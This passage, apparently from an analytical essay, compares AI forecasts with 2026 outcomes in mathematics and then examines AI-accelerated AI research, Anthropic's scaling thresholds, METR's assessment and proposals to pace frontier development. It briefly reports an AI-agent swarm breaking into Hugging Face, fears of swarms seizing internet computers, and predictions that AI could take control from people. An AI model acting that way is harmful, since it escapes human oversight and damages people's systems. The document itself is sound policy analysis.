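OpenAI's October papers alone fully solved about 234 problems. The comparison is rough because most of the 4,000 problems are probably less famous, and perhaps easier, than the conjectures AI Impacts took from Wikipedia.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compares forecasts of the previous eighteen months, including his own, with what happened. Several of the forecasts come from a panel of 339 experts that Tetlock and Karger describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports an earlier survey of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. FrontierMath is a test of very hard problems whose answers a computer can check.

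| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem like a Millennium one by about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |
| Expert panel, 2025 | 60% chance that AI solves a Millennium problem, or substantially helps, by 2040 | September 2026 |
| Todd | 7% chance of such a solution by December 2027 | September 2026 |
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
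| 421 survey respondents | 40% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Most forecasters | no large effect on output or employment yet | none so far |

Superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen.

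*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent, also predicted slightly faster progress than has occurred. Todd puts actual progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, calculated about 65% in February and raised this to about 75% in July. At 75%, an event that the scenario places 24 months ahead arrives after 32 months, so a planner who relied on the scenario would have prepared eight months too soon. Relying on the survey of AI researchers would have made the planner decades late.

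A single early solution could be luck, so it does not prove that the researchers' forecast was unreasonable. If a problem has the same chance of being solved each year and a 50% chance of being solved within thirty years, it has a 4% chance of being solved in the first 21 months. But Navier–Stokes was solved along with dozens of other major problems, and the Riemann hypothesis followed two months later, which is very hard to attribute to luck.

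### Why the forecasts were slow

Todd blames two mistakes for his own misses. In early 2025 he could see that AI had improved faster since 2024, but he did not know whether the faster trend would last. He therefore often forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new, but the new pace continued.

A forecast halfway between two possible dates can mislead a planner in the same way as the hospital's single best guess about the quantum computer. If a danger is equally likely to arrive in 12 months or 24, protection that takes 16 months looks early enough when the planner uses the midpoint of 18, but it has an even chance of being four months late.

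His other mistake was misreading progress on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps multiply a score by the same factor. Going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Five doublings take a score from 2% to 64%, but someone who adds two percentage points each time expects only 12%.

Scores cannot keep doubling as they approach 100%, so at that stage it is better to track the odds, the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved. FrontierMath scores rose from 2% before the survey to 40.7% at the end of 2025, which multiplied the odds by about 34. Another year at that rate gives 96%, close to what happened. But the forecast also depends on where the trend begins. OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the score to 24% by the time some people answered the survey, and from that starting point the odds only doubled in 2025. Another year at that slower rate gives 60%.

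The history of mathematics also encouraged forecasts of slow progress. Assuming a half-life of 100 years for each problem, there was an even chance that anyone would solve one of the six remaining Millennium problems within about 17 years, so expecting AI to solve one by 2054 looked fairly bold. But the half-life estimate came from a period when only people worked on the problems, so it did not account for the effect of much faster AI.

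Todd had also expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. Many mathematicians agreed. In February 2026 Martin Hairer, a Fields medalist, called the subject "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no genuinely new idea from a language model. Lance Fortnow, who quoted him on the blog Computational Complexity (2026), did not disagree but warned that this could change quickly. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, AI had solved none of the problems in Epoch AI's two hardest categories as late as August. Anyone waiting for a success at that level had a few weeks' notice before the Navier–Stokes result.

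An earlier sign came in 2025, when about 35 mathematicians met in Berkeley to write research-level problems for FrontierMath. A graduate student who was there recalls in *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026) that they found ChatGPT could solve many of the problems in 15 minutes.

A few people did predict the speed. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, expected world-class AI mathematicians within a year, which the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". *2025 in AI predictions* lists both Schmidt's forecast and one from Elon Musk, who was sure that AI would be smarter than any human at anything by the end of 2026. In 2025, nobody could have known from their confidence alone to believe Schmidt and not Musk.

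### Acting after the flood

Mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists post new papers on arXiv, a free server where volunteer moderators screen them. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that monthly submissions doubled over eight years to 20,569 in September 2024, then doubled again in two years to 40,363. The latest month also brought almost 9,000 support requests. From 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which Boboris calls a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

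A rejected paper still counts toward the cap, as 闻乐 (2026) points out, so a careful author can lose a month's allowance to two rejections by moderators. The cap also applies only to the person who submits, not to co-authors, so the astronomer who blogs as telescoper (2026) expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting.

Still, acting late does little harm when a protection takes only days to put in place. arXiv could introduce the cap almost at once, and can lift it just as fast. SocArXiv, a smaller server for social science, had already used a similar method in November 2025, when it stopped accepting most papers about AI for about three months. The pause relieved its moderators and gave it time to write a policy, according to its director, Cohen (2026).

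Careers take much longer to adjust. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. DeepTech reports that more than three quarters had lost some motivation for research, and about 17% were paying $200 a month for the top version of ChatGPT, often because they feared falling behind.

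Brandenberger and colleagues warn that the survey is informal. It spread by word of mouth, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. "Less likely to stay" may also mean only slightly less likely. But almost everyone answered before OpenAI's October release, and everyone answered before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Many of the written answers are about institutions more than AI. One person worried most that nobody knew how hiring committees would now judge candidates. Another feared that administrators would choose $2,000 of computing over a $40,000 postdoc, and a third wanted "guidance instead of platitudes". *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future* (Chu, 2026) describes a November panel at MIT that was still discussing whether mathematicians would have jobs. By then, a student who had begun a five-year doctorate in September 2024 was almost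 halfway through.

### What a department could have done in 2024

A department that fully trusted the AI researchers' median of 2054 still had a reason to prepare. If the chance of a breakthrough was the same each year, there was about an 11% chance of one within five years, the length of a doctorate. If ten professors had spent a week planning how to hire and examine people once AI could prove theorems, it would have cost $30,000 in salaries. By the cost-loss rule, the plan was worth making if having it ready when a breakthrough came would save more than about $270,000. One or two students giving up near the end of their doctorates could waste that much.

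Several of the steps being discussed would have been worth taking even if AI had not improved. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) proposes that universities judge candidates more by talks, discussion and oral examination, and less by their lists of papers. This takes up professors' time and may favour people who perform well under pressure, but it shows whether candidates understand their own work, which was already worth knowing in 2024. In May 2026 Etingof had advised students to check any AI output they use and to keep up with the mathematics behind it. That advice takes an afternoon to write, and students needed it more when the models made more mistakes.

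A funder could have paid to expand Lean's library of definitions, which users need before they can state a modern theorem for a computer to check. *Accelerating mathematics* points out that hundreds of definitions are missing. Twenty specialists at $150,000 each would cost $3 million a year. Their work would have helped people find errors in human proofs however fast AI progressed. Only 42% of the problems in OpenAI's October release came with a complete Lean proof, so people still had a great deal to check.

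arXiv could have made an if-then commitment to bring in new moderation tools once submissions reached 30,000 a month. With steady growth between the two September figures, that would have happened in the autumn of 2025, almost a year before the cap. The promise would have cost nothing if submissions had stayed low, although someone would have had to design the tools in advance.

More drastic steps would have been a mistake. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts his prediction as a miss. A mathematics department that had closed its doctoral programme in 2024 would have correctly predicted AI's ability to prove theorems, but would have had nobody to explain 17 million lines of proof. One survey respondent found it equally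 plausible that AI would raise or lower the demand for mathematicians. The department could not have worked out how many students to admit even from a perfect forecast of AI's ability.

Acting late has so far harmed careers more than it has harmed the public. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he expects some once people understand the ideas. In cryptography, however, a mathematical discovery can expose secrets immediately.

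### Why other forecasts may fail differently

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof or a numerical answer. A model can therefore practise on millions of problems and learn from its failures, and a company can try 4,000 problems and publish only the 10% it solves. A hospital cannot experiment with how it runs its wards on that scale. The same forecasters who expected progress in mathematics far too late were right to expect AI to have little effect on output and employment by now, so a planner has little reason to move every AI forecast twenty years earlier.

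The 421 people who predicted FrontierMath so well overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. But they underestimated how much leading AI companies would earn by then, predicting $16 billion a year when the true figure was $30.4 billion. So assuming that forecasts are too slow on technology and too fast on society is not a reliable correction either.

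Nardo argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026) that people who forecast AI well did so by taking steady trends seriously, and that this method does not work for politics or culture. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led *AI 2027*, wrote a scenario called *What 2026 Looks Like*. He correctly predicted that chatbots would reason in notes to themselves and then become agents, and his estimate of the size of the largest training run of 2024 was close. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps, but neither happened to the extent he feared. *AI 2027* also did well on technology, but it predicted that China would merge its AI laboratories by mid-2026, and they still compete.

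Two scenarios from one circle of forecasters are a small sample, but the argument is sound because no one has a long series of measurements for predicting how voters will react to an AI disaster or whether Washington and Beijing will negotiate. The mathematics departments face the same difficulty. They could have used a benchmark to decide when to change their exams, but their budgets depend on what legislators and university presidents conclude from the proofs.

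## AI that speeds up AI research: thresholds and delays in 2026

A better training method goes into the next AI model, which may then find further methods sooner, whereas a new theorem does little to improve the system that proved it. If AI did AI research well enough, each advance could speed up the next, a process called recursive self-improvement. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict many years' worth of progress, measured at the current rate, within a few months.

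Suppose AI does all the research at a laboratory, and each doubling of the AI's ability also doubles the speed of research. The first doubling takes 12 months. Each later one needs 50% more work than the one before, because improvements get harder to find, but the work goes twice as fast. The second doubling therefore takes 1.5/2 = 75% as long, or nine months, and the third takes less than seven. If each doubling instead needed two and a half times as much work as the one before, the second would take 15 months and the third almost 19. Progress accelerates only if research speeds up faster than improvements become harder to find, and nobody knows whether it will. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed the question in a July 2026 note for METR.

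Faster AI research gives planners less time to prepare, even if it harms nobody directly. Laws and security systems still take about as long to put in place, so if AI progress doubles its pace, work on a safeguard that takes a year to build has to begin when the danger would be two years away at the old pace.

### From a promise to pause to a speed limit

Anthropic's if-then commitments of September 2023 included a promise to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace.

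According to Semafor, a board member contrasted the new, more flexible policy with being tied to the mast, as Odysseus was when he had his sailors bind him because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens. A promise to pause is supposed to hold even when competitors race ahead, so competition is a poor reason to abandon it. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Odysseus knew which danger was coming, while Anthropic had to guess in 2023 what a pause would achieve in 2026.

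In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of its models and concluded that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, deals with that possibility by setting a threshold for the speed of progress. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic reaches the threshold when two conditions hold:

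1. Anthropic observes or expects its models' capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research.
2. The automation of research by AI plausibly explains the increase, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The first condition is stricter than it looks because it uses the fastest earlier rate, not the average, for comparison. The second requires only a plausible explanation, which makes an early warning more likely.

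In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report, where its central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators and thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

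METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. If the July models had already crossed it, Anthropic said this at least three and a half months after the crossing, enough time for about seven months of progress at the old pace.

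### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they did the work of two and a half full-time employees, conducted about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, training compute and staff numbers. They did not try the unreleased models themselves.

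Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. They compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
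| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using unpublished evidence as well | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The range of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of method. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative methods fitted the data about equally well. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

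Unreleased models made a large difference to the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then continued at the old rate. The unreleased models make this much harder to believe. A government that relies on public releases would therefore see the trend late and might mistake it for a single jump.

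METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, but thought other factors had probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. One researcher thought hiring was the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now tried far more ideas. The forecast depends on the cause, because a burst of hiring gives a boost that soon levels off, while better AI may keep adding speed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

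Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of the scaling policy, conceded that this made the work harder to verify, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is a sensible reason not to publish the details, but a weaker reason to withhold them from a government. Mowshowitz backs a proposal for Congress to subpoena the full report.

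### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that doubling the pace of progress requires AI to speed up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. She reasons in three steps, starting from effective compute:

**effective compute = training compute × gain from better algorithms**

METR defines growth in effective compute as the factor by which developers would have had to increase computing to get the same improvement from the old algorithms. Suppose better algorithms supplied a share s of past growth, on a logarithmic scale, and training compute keeps growing as before. If overall progress is to go g times as fast, algorithms have to make up the whole difference by improving k times as fast, where

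**k = 1 + (g − 1)/s**

With g = 2, k is 2.5 if algorithms supplied two thirds of past growth and 3 if they supplied half, which matches Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3. She widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

In her second step, Cotra considers what it takes to find better algorithms. Researchers need ideas and chips to test them on. She assumes that labour and computing for experiments matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of computing. If computing grows no faster than before, labour has to increase by a factor of k², or 4 to 9.

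The third step accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more to maintain the doubled pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of this, the gain in labour has to be about tenfold.

Cotra compares this to giving each researcher ten days of working time for every calendar day. It differs from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in one another's way. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had used a similar definition in the spring to argue that Anthropic had probably not achieved even a fourfold gain.

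The tenfold figure depends heavily on the first number in the chain. The table applies the first two steps to METR's range of estimates and leaves out the third.

| Overall progress | Improvement in algorithms | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.5–1.6 times as fast | 2.1–2.6 times as much |
| 1.4 times | 1.6–1.8 times | 2.6–3.2 times |
| 2 times | 2.5–3 times | 6–9 times |
| 3 times | 4–5 times | 16–25 times |

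The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing matter equally. If labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, doubling progress would take only about four or five times as much labour.

Cotra notes that her figure agrees well with informal polls of Anthropic's staff, who voted with emoji that the best internal model made them about twelve times as fast. But METR treated those answers as very loose evidence. Kwa (2026) used a firmer number, that Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. He assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his calculation. The calculation supports a large gain, but doesn't show a tenfold one.

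### What AI still leaves to people

The faster pace still depends on people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described early signs of this. A person with a good idea can now test it much sooner, which may be enough to double the pace of progress. Recursive self-improvement without people would also require the models to generate the ideas. Brinsa points out that METR's assessment is mainly about AI that helps people do research.

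Forecasts of when AI will do research without human researchers rely on extrapolation. Mowshowitz reports that Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's internal data on automation and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The trend could flatten before then, though, because the last parts of a job may be the hardest to automate.

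Many forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can change the date considerably. Paul Christiano, who helped invent training on human preferences, thinks AI could take control from people within six to twelve months.

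A planner can act before settling the date. If the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 were only 20%, a precaution would be worth taking if it cost less than a fifth of the loss it would prevent if automation does come by then. Recent forecasting errors also give some reason not to rely on a late date. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But a plan that works only if full automation comes in 2027 is also bad, because a company or country that has used up its money and political support by then will have none left if automation comes in 2030 instead.

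### Amodei's case for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, the head of Anthropic gave two reasons for slowing the whole industry. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face by a swarm of AI agents. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

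He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because nobody would have known how to use the time. Current models are capable enough to misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believed that an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the danger. On this argument, delay has more option value in 2026 than in 2023 because people would learn more from it.

Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, that democratic countries coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and that the United States seek an agreement with China. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

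His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlined a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators. The law would also limit the pace of development by imposing a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, during which a company may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei wants to prevent AI from building its successors without human involvement, but still let companies use AI for routine work such as filtering data.

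Anthropic also adopted two delays without waiting for a law. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. No security incident prompted the delay, and Amodei was prepared to extend it. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models.

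### What the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, used its own forecasting model to estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The group suspects that this estimate is slightly too low. The delay has so little effect because research continues during those six weeks, and the training run can use whatever researchers discover before it starts.

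The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic applied it to every new model, because researchers would go without their best tool each time. The AI Futures Project estimates that this repeated wait would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All of these estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

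None of the measures comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei wanted. By these estimates, even the longest wait in his proposed law would gain less than half a year, unless the agency extended it.

But two to three days is a poor measure of the training delay's benefit, because the delay was meant to protect the model from theft. Suppose the new protection will be ready in mid-January. If Anthropic had trained the model on schedule, thieves would have had six more weeks to steal it while it was poorly protected. The delay removes those weeks of exposure even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. This kind of delay is useful to a company that planned late because it puts the safeguard in place before the model exists, and it works even if nobody else slows down.

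The value of the waiting period likewise depends on what people do with it. Suppose testers find half of a model's serious faults within 30 days of training, and half of the remainder in each further 30 days. The share they have found after t days is

**1 − 2^(−t/30)**

They would find 28% of the faults in 14 days, 75% in 60 days and 88% in 90. On these assumptions, going from two weeks to two months would uncover far more additional faults than going from two months to three. A company could replace the invented 30 days with a real figure by checking how long its past faults took to discover.

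Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that caution on this scale is ruinously expensive.

### Waiting for an incident

Anthropic delayed its training run as a precaution. A company could instead wait for an incident and then fix its cause, which has some advantages.

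After an incident, a company usually has a definite fault to repair, so it is fairly clear when work can resume. Anthropic's delay has no clear end, because nobody can say exactly when a model's alignment is good enough. An incident is also more persuasive than a trend, especially to staff and investors who distrust forecasts.

However, a company that acts only after incidents relies on the first ones being small. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe. A planner can use both kinds of evidence, as Amodei did in September, by choosing which safeguards to repair based on past incidents and using the trend to estimate how much time is left to repair them.

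### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, objects to letting AI companies decide this for themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that it comes second to Anthropic's commercial ambitions, since the company went ahead with its stock market listing. He also doubts that embedded evaluators will stay independent. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires their presence and punishes violations, but he expects that evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's staff and earn a fraction of their pay will eventually apply for jobs there.

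METR's assessment gave him some support. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic offered a job to a member of METR's team, who declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between safety and capabilities. But METR took no payment, disclosed all of this, and published a less reassuring conclusion than Anthropic's public statement in August. The evaluators were evidently willing to disagree with the company, but they could not require it to show them anything.

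Amodei is asking for a law, so he would agree with Karpf that voluntary measures are not enough. Karpf replies that Anthropic favours rules that it already follows and that burden its competitors. His objection is a good reason for legislators to write the details themselves, but it doesn't make a waiting period a bad idea.

The harder objection, which Anthropic itself raised in February, is that a company slowing down alone lets less careful rivals take the lead. Suppose two companies are racing, a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000, and slowing down would mean a loss of 20 for each company.

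| | Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss | Cost of slowing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither slows | 10% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| One slows | 9% | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Both slow | 4% | 40 | 40 | 80 |

With these numbers, slowing down is a mistake for one company alone but clearly worthwhile if all companies do it together. Anthropic could therefore drop its promise to pause alone and then ask the government to slow everyone down without contradicting itself. It still delayed its own training run, partly because protecting its weights benefits Anthropic and the public whatever its rivals do. Amodei also believes that good practices spread because job candidates ask other companies to match them. He called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the delay at least signals that Anthropic was willing to make a real sacrifice.

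Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic must stay near the front for its example to have the most influence, but that doing so also draws its rivals into a faster race. If the rivals' safety practices remain inadequate, better practices spread too slowly to make up for the faster race.

The same problem arises between the United States and China. Amodei considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Lifland replies that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so slowing down only in the United States cannot be enough. The AI Futures Project proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then try to negotiate. If China refused,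 the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing the lead. This plan gives more weight to the size of the danger than Amodei's does, but it depends on how China responds, and nobody has a trend from which to predict that.

A legal waiting period for American companies is easier to achieve, although Lifland calls a start in January 2027 a generous assumption. Congress would have to define what makes a model "significantly" more capable, and inspectors would need to see how companies use models that the public has never heard of. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI would advance as much during a year spent drafting the law as it used to in two years. Until the law passes, the waiting period is 14 days, which one company has promised voluntarily. That company dropped its last promise to pause after less than two and a half years.
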